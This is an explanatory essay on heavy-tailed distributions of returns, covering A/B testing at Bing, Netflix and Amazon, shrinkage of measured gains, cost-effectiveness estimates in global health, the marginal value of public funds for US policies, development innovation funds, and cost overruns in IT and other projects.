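Suppose a company has 20 million users. At Bing's level of noise, a single test with all of them has a standard error of about 0.029%. If the company instead splits them into twenty tests of a million users, each test has a standard error of 0.13%. A true gain of 0.1% would stand out in the large test but not in a small one. A true gain of 1.5% would be more than eleven standard errors above zero even in a small test.

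Now suppose the company launches only changes that measure at least five standard errors above zero. It will then catch nearly all changes with a true effect above seven standard errors, which is 0.2% in the large test and 0.9% in a small one. In a power-law tail, the changes with effects above x contribute value in proportion to x^(−(μ−1)). The standard error falls with the square root of the number of users n, so the value of one test grows as

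n^((μ−1)/2).

The table applies this formula to the example, counting the value of the single large test as 1.

| Tail exponent μ | Value of one small test | Value of twenty small tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.64 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Splitting users among many small tests produces more value than running a few large ones if the tail exponent μ is below 3, and less if it is above 3. Azevedo and colleagues prove this threshold for very small tests, provided that μ is above 1 and the average idea is harmful. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), draws the same contrast between the two strategies. Strictly, a log-normal distribution favors large tests. But over the range of effects that a company can detect, a wide log-normal can look like a power law with μ well below 3, so many small tests may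 still be better.

For Bing, Azevedo and colleagues calculated that a test with a million users would capture 75% of the value of one with 20 million. They also estimated that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise total gains by 18.5%, because each test would have a sixth fewer users but lose only about 1% of its value. In the 2019 version, they estimate the increase at 17.05% and add that the change would be profitable even if each test had fixed costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

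This estimate assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones. Bing may have such ideas among the changes that never reach an A/B test. In some areas, about 20% of developed changes fail an earlier evaluation and go no further. That evaluation seems to predict A/B test results poorly, although the evidence comes from only part of Bing.

Running many small tests can be worthwhile even without a heavy tail. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted normal distributions to the effects in three Netflix programmes. For the one they examined in detail, the best policy was to run several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix did, assuming that tests cost nothing and that Netflix has enough untested ideas of similar quality.

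The two results are compatible. When the tail is light and the average idea is harmful, a tiny test has almost no value because its evidence is too weak to justify a launch. Splitting users into groups smaller than the best test size therefore wastes them, but for Netflix that size was far below the several million users in a typical test. If μ is below 3, there is no size below which splitting users further is wasteful.

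A company choosing the size of its tests should consider the average effect of its ideas as well as the tail exponent. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact formula for the value of a test when effects follow a normal distribution. If the average effect is zero, even weak evidence can change the decision, and the formula implies that the value of a small test grows with the square root of its size. The twenty small tests would then be worth at least 4.5 times as much as the large one, despite the normal distribution's light tail.

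### How far to discount a measured gain

marketingbs describes a dispute that will be familiar to many companies. A team reports that the 23 changes it launched raised sales per visitor by a total of 28%, yet sales per visitor have fallen slightly over the year. Other events may have reduced sales, but the team has probably also overestimated its gains. It launched the changes with the best measured results, and those are disproportionately the ones that had good luck in their tests.

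Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate toward the average of comparable changes. In the empirical Bayes version, a company first estimates the distribution of true effects from its past tests. For each new result, it then calculates the average true effect of changes that would produce such a result. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with variance τ², and the standard error of the test is s, then *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) gives the standard formula as

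estimate = B × measured effect + (1 − B) × average effect, where B = τ²/(τ² + s²).

B is the same for every result from tests of the same size. With the average and variance that Azevedo and colleagues matched to the Bing data, and a standard error of 0.0224%, B is 0.40. The company would therefore discount every gain, large or small, by about 60%.

With a heavy tail, the discount depends on the size of the result. Azevedo and colleagues report how good a result must be to justify launching a change at different costs. At each threshold, the estimated true effect equals the cost, which gives the estimates in the first three rows of the table. The last row uses an approximation for the far tail.

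| Measured gain | Standard errors above zero | Estimate with the heavy tail | Estimate with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.224% | 10 | 0.219% | 0.088% |

The result in the second row would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, yet the best estimate of the true effect is only about a fifth of the measured gain. Nearly all changes at Bing have tiny effects, so a likely explanation is that an ordinary change had a lucky test. If the noise is normal, it is practically impossible for luck alone to add ten standard errors, but some changes do have effects that large. For very large measured gains, the expected overstatement is about (μ + 1)s² divided by the measured gain, so it shrinks as the gain grows.

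A company that wrongly assumes a normal distribution would therefore overvalue its mediocre results and undervalue its best ones. In simulations, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found that normal shrinkage performed worse as the tail of true effects became heavier, and that a hybrid method did significantly better. Coey and Cunningham's method does not require choosing a distribution. It randomly splits each test in two and uses the results of one half to predict those of the other.

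### When a result is too good to be true

All these discounts assume that sampling noise is the only error. Experimenters have a rule, Twyman's law, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applies it to a test in which a new web page seemed to raise the conversion rate, the share of visitors who take a desired action, by 337%. Three of 82 visitors to the old page converted, compared with 12 of 75 to the new one. The difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01).

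To judge such a result, they calculate the false positive risk, the chance that a significant improvement is not real. If a share π of all ideas have no effect, and power is the chance that a test detects a real improvement, then at the usual 5% level

false positive risk = 0.025π / (0.025π + power × (1 − π)).

Kohavi and his co-authors examined a test that reported a 337% gain. The test had so few visitors that its power to detect a realistic improvement was about 3%. Even if a third of ideas work, the highest success rate they considered, a statistically significant gain in such a test has a 63% chance of being a false positive. With 80% power, the chance would be 6%. They had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft, and had never seen a gain anywhere near 337%.

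In a more recent case, a marketing study of 919 visits reported that changing square elements of a web page to rounded ones increased clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites, each with 1.9 to 2.9 million users. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

These cases are consistent with shrinkage under a heavy tail. The gains were large as percentages because the tests were small, but the 337% gain was only about 2.6 standard errors above zero, and the 55% gain only about 2.1. Heavy-tailed shrinkage would therefore discount both heavily.

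The conflict arises for results that are many standard errors from zero, which shrinkage leaves almost unchanged. A software fault can easily produce such a result. When the Wikimedia Foundation tested rounded corners on its donation box, the estimated effect was −15%, which staff found implausible. A statistician noticed that a bug had distorted the split between the two groups. Azevedo and colleagues mention that a new page can look worse in a test because only its visitors go through a redirect, which takes extra time. Even if true effects were light-tailed, a few tests with faults like these could make them appear heavy-tailed. Azevedo and colleagues removed every test with signs of trouble, such as unexpected group sizes, but any faults they missed would matter most in the tail.

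Repeating a test helps to tell a real success from a fault in the test. In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested a different way to display ad headlines on Bing. Managers gave the idea low priority, and it waited more than six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose so much that it set off an automatic alert for results that seem too good to be true. The gain was real, and GoodUI's *6 Tests By Ronny Kohavi* notes that it replicated multiple times.

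Replication can't correct a poor choice of measure. Kohavi (2012) describes a Bing test in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, presumably because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. An agent that selected changes by revenue would have picked this one, and repeating the test would probably have shown the same gains.

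### Heavy tails across users

A few product changes may have far larger effects than the rest, and this heavy tail makes it more valuable to search for better ideas. There may also be a heavy tail across users, where a few spend or do far more than the rest. It doesn't make the search more valuable, and mainly makes the effect of each change harder to measure.

Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data*, studied 699 trials in Amazon's supply chain. The trials randomised products instead of users, but their outcomes were also heavy-tailed. In one trial, the most popular 20% of products accounted for nearly 80% of demand. The average density exponent of the outcomes was 2.32, so μ was about 1.3. This is similar to the exponent at Bing, but it describes how outcomes vary between products within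 a trial and doesn't show how much effects vary between trials.

With such a tail, a few best-selling products that happen to fall into one group can determine the result. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore tried capping the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. Capping can hide a real effect on the largest products, so to check whether it helped, they estimated the effect from one part of each trial and compared that estimate with the plain difference in averages in the rest. That difference is noisy but correct on average, so over hundreds of trials the more accurate method comes closer to it. Capping clearly improved the estimates, and using the plain difference in averages as the estimate performed worst of the methods they compared.

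Bing's success rate largely avoids this problem. Each user's rate lies between 0% and 100%, so no single user can dominate the average of millions. It is therefore safer with the success rate than with revenue to assume that the noise is normal and to conclude that the changes themselves caused the extreme results.

Heavy-tailed user data can also bias decisions in one direction. In *Beyond Normality*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used real data on how many videos people had published on an online platform. They repeatedly drew a control group of 100 and a treatment group of 1,000 from the same data, so any difference was due to chance. In standard t-tests, the treatment group scored significantly better too often and significantly worse too rarely. A small control group usually misses the most active users, which makes both its average and its estimated error too low.

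Companies often show a risky change to only a small group. This biases the test against the change, so the company may reject good ideas. The overall rate of false positives can still look correct because the errors in the two directions nearly cancel. Groups of equal size remove most of the bias when the change has little effect on the shape of the data. Gong and colleagues calculate that otherwise, many common measures need hundreds of millions of observations for a reliable test. Their formula requires μ to be above 4, so it would not apply to a power law as heavy-tailed as the one in the Amazon trials.

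### Beyond one mature search engine

Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to newer products or to very different settings, such as anti-poverty programmes. Bing's engineers had already found most of the easy improvements, and anecdotal evidence suggests that significant effects are more common in Microsoft products that have been tested for less time. A newer product's typical gains could be larger than Bing's, which would reduce the share of total gains that comes from rare successes, or its rare successes could be even larger than Bing's.

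The evidence for heavy tails at other companies is suggestive but more limited. The 2019 article by Azevedo and colleagues cites signs of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. The Netflix study fitted only normal distributions, so it doesn't show how heavy the tails are at Netflix. Kohavi and colleagues cite Analytics Toolkit's review of 1,001 tests, in which the median gain was 0.1% and the average was 2.1%. A heavy tail of true effects could explain the gap, but these are measured gains, so lucky results in small tests could also have raised the average.

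The best launch policy also differs between companies. At Bing, the average idea slightly reduced the success rate, so a change needed some positive evidence to justify a launch, even if launching cost nothing. In the Amazon trials, Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated that the best policy was to launch any change whose measured effect was no more than 1.2 standard errors below zero. This threshold is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.4 standard errors below zero to 0.4 above. Compared with Amazon's usual policy of launching only significantly positive changes, the looser rule would have more than doubled the estimated financial gains. A rule that set the threshold for each trial using only earlier trials also more than doubled the gains.

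## Public programmes, aid and health interventions

Governments and charities also run randomised trials, but their programmes produce results as different as extra years of schooling, prevented deaths and avoided carbon emissions. To compare them, analysts usually divide each programme's estimated benefit by its cost. These ratios vary enormously, which has led many donors to conclude that choosing the right programme matters more than giving more money. Some of the variation is real, but some comes from errors in the estimates and from dividing by cost.

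### The spread in global health

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case for this conclusion in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013). He used estimates for 108 health interventions from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a large 2006 reference work. The estimates are in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a health condition, weighted by its severity. Someone who spends ten years deaf, at a weight of one third, and then dies five years early loses 5 + 10 × ⅓ = 8.3 DALYs.

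The interventions averted between 0.02 and 300 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per $1,000, with a median of 5. If all of them received equal funding, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit. The differences were large even among interventions for HIV and AIDS. Compared with surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common in people with AIDS, antiretroviral drugs were about 50 times as cost-effective and education for high-risk groups was about 1,400 times as cost-effective.

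By these figures, the best intervention is 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. More of that ratio comes from the bottom of the list than from the upper tail, since the median intervention is 250 times as cost-effective as the worst, and the best is 60 times as cost-effective as the median. A donor who picked an intervention at random would avert about 23 DALYs per $1,000 on average, and the best intervention averts about 13 times as many.

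### Errors that multiply

The estimates at the top of a cost-effectiveness ranking are the most likely to be wrong. The reference work DCP2 ranked treatment of intestinal worms second among all interventions, at $3.41 per DALY, or 293 DALYs per $1,000. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet behind this figure (*Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*). Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY, or about 3 DALYs per $1,000, which is below the median.

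Nearly all of the supposed benefit came from curing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the symptom as having it, which overstated the number of cases twentyfold. It also applied a count for a million children to a group of about 209,000, inflating the figure another fivefold. It then used a severity weight of 0.463, which was for a different symptom, instead of the correct 0.024. Together these errors overstated the harm from the symptom almost 2,000-fold. GiveWell considered the corrected figure too pessimistic, partly because it left out long-term effects. Its own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY.

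To estimate cost-effectiveness, analysts multiply several uncertain numbers, such as how many people are ill, how severely, and what share of them the treatment cures, then divide by the cost. An error in any of these numbers scales the whole estimate up or down. Many independent errors like this tend to produce a log-normal total error, whereas the sampling noise in Bing's tests was close to normal.

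This changes how shrinkage works. Suppose that true cost-effectiveness is log-normal and that the error multiplies it by an independent log-normal factor with a median of 1. Shrinkage then applies to logarithms. If an intervention measures k times as cost-effective as the median, its true value is as likely to be above as below

k^B times the median, where B = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²).

Here σ_V and σ_e are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the true values and of the errors. If the two are equal, B is 0.5. An intervention that seems 10 times as good as the median is then probably about 3 times as good, and one that seems 60 times as good is probably about 8 times as good. The highest estimates therefore need the largest discounts, whereas the largest measured gains at Bing needed almost none.

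Nobody knows the right value of B for health interventions. *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites a calculation by researcher Greg Lewis. If estimates and true values had a correlation of 0.9, the top interventions would be about half as cost-effective as they look. With a correlation of 0.5, the same method implies they would be one-fiftieth as cost-effective as they look.

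The estimated cost-effectiveness of insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria, has fallen about fifteenfold. The 2006 reference work estimated that they averted 90 DALYs per $1,000. GiveWell's 2022 figure of just under $5,000 per life saved in some countries corresponds to about 6, if saving a life averts 30 DALYs. Some of the drop occurred because donors had already paid for nets in the best places, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to errors in the original estimate. Bednets still rank among the best options GiveWell knows of. The median intervention has not had the same scrutiny, and its estimate might fall just as much, so we can't infer from the drop for bednets how far the spread would shrink.

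### Other collections of estimates

80,000 Hours looked for the same pattern in later and different collections, and the table shows the larger ones. WHO-CHOICE is a World Health Organization project, and the British figures come from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimates the dollar benefit of US social programmes per dollar spent, and its row includes only programmes with positive benefits. The last column assumes every intervention receives the same amount of money.

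| Collection | Median | Mean | Average of the top 2.5% | Share of benefit from the top 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease Control Priorities, second edition (DALYs per $1,000) | 5 | 23 | 250 | 27% |
| Disease Control Priorities, third edition (DALYs per $1,000) | 4 | 17 | 170 | 25% |
| WHO-CHOICE, average costs (DALYs per $1,000) | 12 | 29 | 310 | 27% |
| WHO-CHOICE, incremental costs (DALYs per $1,000) | 7 | 41 | 670 | 41% |
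| British public health (healthy years per £1,000) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 39% |
| US social programmes (benefit per dollar) | 5 | 22 | 360 | 41% |

These shares fit either a log-normal with σ between about 1.3 and 1.7, the same range as for the recent citation data, or a Pareto distribution with μ between 1.3 and 1.6. The top 2.5% of the first collection is only about three interventions, far too few to tell the two shapes apart.

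The agreement between collections is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them consist of estimates, mostly built by multiplying uncertain numbers, and errors could widen every distribution in a similar way. The Education Endowment Foundation's data on British schooling are less noisy, since most figures are averages over many studies, and they have much less spread. The best interventions were only 2.3 times as cost-effective as the median. But the data also cover fewer and more similar interventions, which would narrow the spread too.

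Another part of the spread comes from grouping different kinds of programme together. Among all the US social programmes with positive benefits, the top 2.5% were about 16 times as good as the mean. They were 6 times as good within school and preschool education and 3 times within criminal justice, although smaller groups are also less likely to include an extreme case. Effects also depend on location. The malaria death rate is about 50 times as high in Burkina Faso as in India, so the same bed net prevents far more deaths there. In Britain, even the top 2.5% of public health measures added fewer healthy years per pound than the average intervention in poorer countries added per dollar.

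About a fifth of the US programmes did more harm than good, and their losses were also heavy-tailed. The median harmful programme lost $0.80 per dollar spent, while the worst 2.5% lost an average of $140. The health collections include almost no harmful interventions, perhaps because researchers seldom run expensive trials of interventions that look unpromising.

Donors can't always fund the interventions with the best estimates. For example, the Gates Foundation and the large aid agencies already pay for most childhood vaccination, one of the most cost-effective interventions in the 2006 data. But these collections omit most research and political advocacy, which are hard to test and may include some of the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, not the 8 to 20 times in the data. It didn't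 calculate this range, but it is hard to dispute that the data overstate the ratio.

### Programmes that repay their cost

Health economists usually divide by what a programme costs to run. Governments have reason to divide by something else, because some programmes later raise tax revenue or reduce other spending. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, compared 133 US policies of the past half-century by their marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

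MVPF = what recipients would pay for the policy / its net cost to the government.

The net cost includes all later effects on the budget. Giving someone a dollar has an MVPF of 1 if it doesn't change their behaviour. If a policy benefits its recipients and brings in at least as much money as it costs, the MVPF is infinite by definition.

One of Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's examples is admitting an additional student to Florida International University. The economist Seth Zimmerman had compared applicants just above and just below the university's admission threshold, who were otherwise very similar. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser converted his results into costs per admitted student.

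| Item | Effect on the government's net cost |
|---|---|
| Spending on the student's education | +$11,403 |
| Fees that the student pays | −$3,184 |
| Savings at community colleges | −$5,601 |
| Lower tax revenue in the first seven years, while the student earns less | +$2,035 |
| Higher tax revenue in years 8 to 14 | −$7,274 |
| Projected higher tax revenue up to age 65 | −$21,823 |
| Net cost | about −$24,400 |

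The student gains about $112,800 over a lifetime after taxes and fees. Because the government also gains, the MVPF is infinite.

The MVPF would be infinite even if we counted only the first 14 years, which Zimmerman observed directly. The government would be ahead by only $2,622 and the student by $17,337. But this result is sensitive to the estimated rise in earnings in years 8 to 14. If the rise had been 40% smaller, the policy would have cost the government $288 and the MVPF would have been about 20. If it had been 50% smaller, the MVPF would have been about 2.7, similar to that of a well-run insurance programme.

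Of the 133 policies, those that invested directly in the health and education of low-income children did best, with average MVPFs above 5. Four large expansions of children's health insurance returned an average of $1.78 to the government for every dollar spent, and three of the four repaid their full cost. Most policies for adults had an MVPF between 0.5 and 2. Some programmes for children did little better, including job training and college subsidies that did not lead more students to enrol or finish.

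### Heavy tails created by division

Perry Preschool was a small programme for poor children in Michigan in the 1960s. The government recovered 92% of its cost, so each dollar of spending had a net cost of 8 cents. Recipients valued what that dollar bought at about $3.50, which gives a marginal value of public funds (MVPF) of about 44. A more conventional benefit-cost ratio counts the recovered 92 cents as a benefit and divides by the full dollar, which gives about 4.4. Abecedarian, a similar programme in North Carolina, had an MVPF of 12 and a conventional ratio of about 3.4. Perry's MVPF is therefore nearly four times Abecedarian's, while its conventional ratio is about 30% higher.

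The MVPF is also much more sensitive to error. If the government had recovered 96% of Perry's cost instead of 92%, the MVPF would have doubled to 88. When Hendren and Sprung-Keyser included the estimated savings from lower crime, the programme repaid its full cost and the MVPF became infinite.

Division by a number that can be close to zero produces a heavy tail even if nothing else about the policies is heavy-tailed. Suppose that recipients value every policy at W dollars per dollar spent, and that the net cost C varies between policies, with a probability density f(0) at zero. For large x,

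Pr(W/C > x) = Pr(0 < C < W/x) ≈ f(0) · W / x.

The tail of the MVPF distribution is a power law with μ = 1, so the mean is infinite, even if net costs follow a normal distribution. If net costs had a mean of $0.80 and a standard deviation of $0.40, and W were $1.50, about 2% of policies would have an infinite MVPF, 0.2% would have a finite one above 100, and 0.02% would have a finite one above 1,000. The formula for the tail is the same whether the variation in costs is real or comes from measurement error.

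An agent that ranked policies by estimated MVPF would therefore favour those whose estimated net cost happened to be near or below zero. Subtracting the net cost from the benefits, instead of dividing by it, would correct this error. If a public dollar could buy $1.50 of benefit elsewhere, Perry's net gain would be about $3.40 per dollar spent, and increasing the share of the cost recovered to 96% would add only about 6 cents.

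Hendren and Sprung-Keyser deal with the problem mainly by pooling similar policies and drawing conclusions about broad groups. They also report how uncertain the individual results are. The government gained an estimated $7,014 per woman covered (95% interval $1,178 to $12,971) from expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, to pregnant women and infants, so the expansion very likely repaid its cost. The 1981 cut in the top US income tax rate also had an infinite estimated MVPF, but its interval ran from below 1 to infinity.

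The ratios in global health are less exposed to this problem because a treatment's delivery cost is always positive, but they would have it too if analysts subtracted savings from that cost. Smallpox eradication cost about $1.5 billion and had saved more than 100 million lives by 2013, which Ord puts at less than $15 per life. It also saved enough money on vaccination, treatment and lost work to repay its whole cost every few months, so its net cost per life saved was negative.

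### From trials to practice

All these ratios start from a measured effect, and published effects tend to be larger than those governments achieve. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares the two for nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two large US nudge units, which run such trials for government agencies, the average was 1.4 points.

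The nudge units reported all their trials, whereas journals prefer statistically significant results. A trial with a standard error of 4 percentage points is significant only if it finds an effect of about 8 points or more, so the small trials that get published are mostly those whose estimates were high by chance. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by small trials, explains about 70% of the gap between the published effects and the nudge units' effects. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves, so only a small part could come from nudges losing their effect when governments adopt them.

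Even an accurate trial may poorly predict a programme's results elsewhere. The economist Eva Vivalt, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, used the average result of earlier studies of a type of development programme to predict the result of each new study. The typical prediction was off by 99% of the predicted effect. For example, if earlier studies found that a programme raised test scores by 0.5 standard deviations, the next study had only about an even chance of finding an effect between zero and one standard deviation. The average error was 0.18 standard deviations, larger than the average effect of 0.12.

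Part of this error is chance variation in the studies, and part reflects real differences between places and between ways of running a programme. Only the real differences help an agent choose where to expand a programme, and telling them apart from chance variation takes several trials in each place.

### A fund for development innovations

A funder can also support many untested ideas, as venture capitalists do, and expect the benefits of a few to justify the cost of all of them. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) began trying this in 2010 through a fund called Development Innovation Ventures, which gave up to $100,000 for pilots, up to $1 million for rigorous tests and up to $15 million for expansion. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded the fund, studied its first 43 awards with three colleagues.

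The researchers could not value most of the 41 innovations that these awards supported, because many had no good data on their effects or produced benefits that are hard to express in money, such as fairer elections. They therefore calculated a lower bound on the portfolio's ratio of benefits to costs. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, nine innovations had reached more than a million people, and five of these had good enough data on their effects. The researchers counted only the benefits of those five and divided them by the cost of the whole portfolio.

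The benefit of each innovation was the number of people reached times the net benefit per person. The fund took credit only for a share of that benefit equal to its share of the money spent on developing the innovation. *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer, 2023) gives the example of reading glasses for workers whose close vision has declined with age. In a trial, glasses raised the productivity of tea pickers by 22%, which the researchers halved to 11% to be cautious. Buyers in 43 countries had received 6.8 million pairs. The fund's award of $430,000 was 5% of the development money, and its share of the net benefit was $31.8 million, or 74 times the award.

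The five innovations produced $281 million in benefits through 2019, at least 17 times the portfolio's cost of $16 million. Glasses accounted for about 11% of the benefits, and stickers urging Kenyan minibus passengers to complain about dangerous driving accounted for about 1%. The other three (water treatment dispensers, software for community health workers and digital attendance monitoring) therefore produced nearly 90%.

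Duflo and Kremer (2023) compare this to venture capital, where a few "superstar" investments produce most of the returns. The comparison is plausible, but the lower-bound method can't establish it. The method sets the value of 36 innovations to zero, so the five would produce all the measured benefits even if the others had been just as valuable. The number of people reached is better evidence of concentration, because the researchers counted it across the portfolio. The five innovations accounted for over 75 million of the about 99 million people reached.

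The Global Innovation Fund applied much the same method to 38 innovations it had supported between 2015 and 2018. Its *Social Rate of Return* (2023) reports that five of them together returned at least $5 for every dollar spent on all 38. The individual benefit-cost ratios of those five ranged from 3 for Paga, a Nigerian payments company, to 128 for Development Media International, which promotes family planning on the radio.

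Those ratios depend heavily on how the Global Innovation Fund divided credit with other funders. One Acre Fund, which provides small farmers with credit and supplies, produced the largest total benefit, $710 million, but the Global Innovation Fund claimed only 10% of it, compared with 65% of the radio campaign's $526 million. The campaign therefore accounts for 59% of the benefits the Global Innovation Fund attributes to itself, but only 31% of the total benefits of the five. The Global Innovation Fund acknowledges that there is no single correct way to allocate credit.

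The Trump administration closed USAID's fund in 2025, and the fund's former leaders reopened it the next year as an independent non-profit with $48 million from two private donors, according to Fortune (2026). The new DIV Fund advertises $39 in social returns per dollar, up from $17, but its website doesn't explain the new figure. We should expect some increase, because a successful innovation keeps reaching people while the original award stays the same.

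### Effect, cost and reach

The total benefit of a programme depends on its effect on each person, its cost per person and the number of people it reaches. Any of these could produce a heavy tail, but the evidence is stronger for cost and reach than for effects.

AidGrade, a database of trials in international development, expresses each effect in standard deviations of whatever the trial measured. On this scale, the effects are roughly normally distributed, with a slightly heavier tail on the positive side. But the scale doesn't reflect how much each outcome matters. 80,000 Hours notes that curing 20% of patients of the common cold counts the same as curing 20% of patients of cancer. Benefits per person could therefore be much more unequal than AidGrade's figures. They are probably less unequal than the gap between a cold and cancer suggests, because even a preventive programme that saves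 lives may do little for the average person it reaches, as many would have stayed well anyway.

Dividing benefits by cost adds variation. In the 2006 health data, benefits per dollar were more spread out than benefits, because expensive interventions were not reliably more effective. If effects and costs are independent and both are log-normal with σ = 1, the top 1% of programmes account for 9% of the total when measured by effect and 18% when measured by effect per dollar. A low enough cost can also make up for a doubtful effect. GiveWell came to believe that deworming probably does little, but it was so cheap that a small chance of a large rise in adult earnings still made it about as cost-effective as bednets.

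The number of people a programme reaches can vary even more. Each pair of glasses was worth about $94 in the calculation for USAID's fund, so the project was worth over $600 million at 6.8 million pairs. It would have been worth less than $1 million if it had stopped at 10,000. Reaching that scale takes years and depends on governments, companies and later funders as well as on the original award. The heavy tail therefore appears largely in results that accumulate over time, as it does for firms.

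Funders can partly predict which innovations will spread. According to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021), which summarizes research by Kremer and his colleagues, innovations were more likely to spread if they had a low cost per person, used the distribution network of a large business or government, and had undergone rigorous trials with development economists. These patterns come from only 41 innovations, and economists may prefer to work on projects that already look promising. Seventeen percent of the pilots and 25% of the projects at the testing stage reached a million people, but Kremer reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

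Reach is also much easier to measure than benefit. Of the nine innovations that reached more than a million people, four had no estimate of their effects that the researchers considered good enough to use. A funder that selected projects by reach would have rated all nine as successes.

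## Losses: project overruns, data breaches and wars

A shareholder or venture investor can lose only the money invested, but other actions can cost far more than planned. Montreal spent more than eight times its budget on the 1976 Olympics and took 30 years to pay off the debt, according to *Regression to the Tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2020). An agent whose own reward can't fall below some minimum may ignore such losses, but someone else still bears them. Data on gains don't show how heavy the tail of losses is, so we need separate data on losses.

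### IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from companies and half from US government agencies. The records include both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of the projects.

The median project cost what its planners expected, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The most extreme case, a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, accounts for about 6 of the 80 percentage points of average overrun. The most expensive project cost $8.7 billion, about 15% of the sample's total spending.

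The researchers used the procedure of Clauset and colleagues to fit a power law to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate. The density exponent was 2.3, so μ is about 1.3, which implies an infinite variance. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.06, but the error rose to 0.2 when they resampled the data and let the cut-off vary. Delays had a thinner tail, with a μ of 2.3. For costs, the power law fitted better than a log-normal, but that comparison covered all projects over budget, not just those that cost more than twice their estimate.

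The exponent depends heavily on the cut-off. It is 2.2 for all projects over budget and falls below 1 for cut-offs between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues go too far in concluding that the average overrun of IT projects does not exist, because only about a hundred projects cost more than seven times their estimate, and the exponent rises above 1 again at higher cut-offs. But the sample probably leaves out some of the worst cases, because it excludes cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to share their data.

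One proposed explanation for the heavy tail is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another. A simulation tested this with a project of 300 parts, each budgeted at one unit. About half of the parts affected no others, most of the rest affected between one and five, one affected 25, and another affected 75. In each run, one randomly chosen part went over budget by up to 280 units. The same overrun then spread to every part that depended on it, then to the parts that depended on those, and so on. Across 5,000 runs, the total costs had a tail with a μ of about 1.5.

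The simulation shows that one local problem can produce a very large overrun, but it is weak evidence that real overruns arise this way. The fitted tail starts at 29 times the planned cost, far above most real overruns, and simulated costs can't exceed about 280 times the plan. The power-law fit also had a p-value of 0.07, so it would fail the test Clauset and colleagues recommend.

### Other kinds of project

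Some kinds of project have much smaller and more predictable overruns than others. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared 11,011 projects of 23 kinds. The table shows nine of those kinds.

| Kind of project | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
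| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

IT projects and hydroelectric dams have nearly the same average overrun, but dams are twice as likely to go more than 50% over budget. The average for IT therefore depends more on a few extreme projects. A high average can also come from overruns on nearly every project. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) reports that 61% of solar projects finish on or under budget, compared with 3% of nuclear power plants and none of the Olympic Games.

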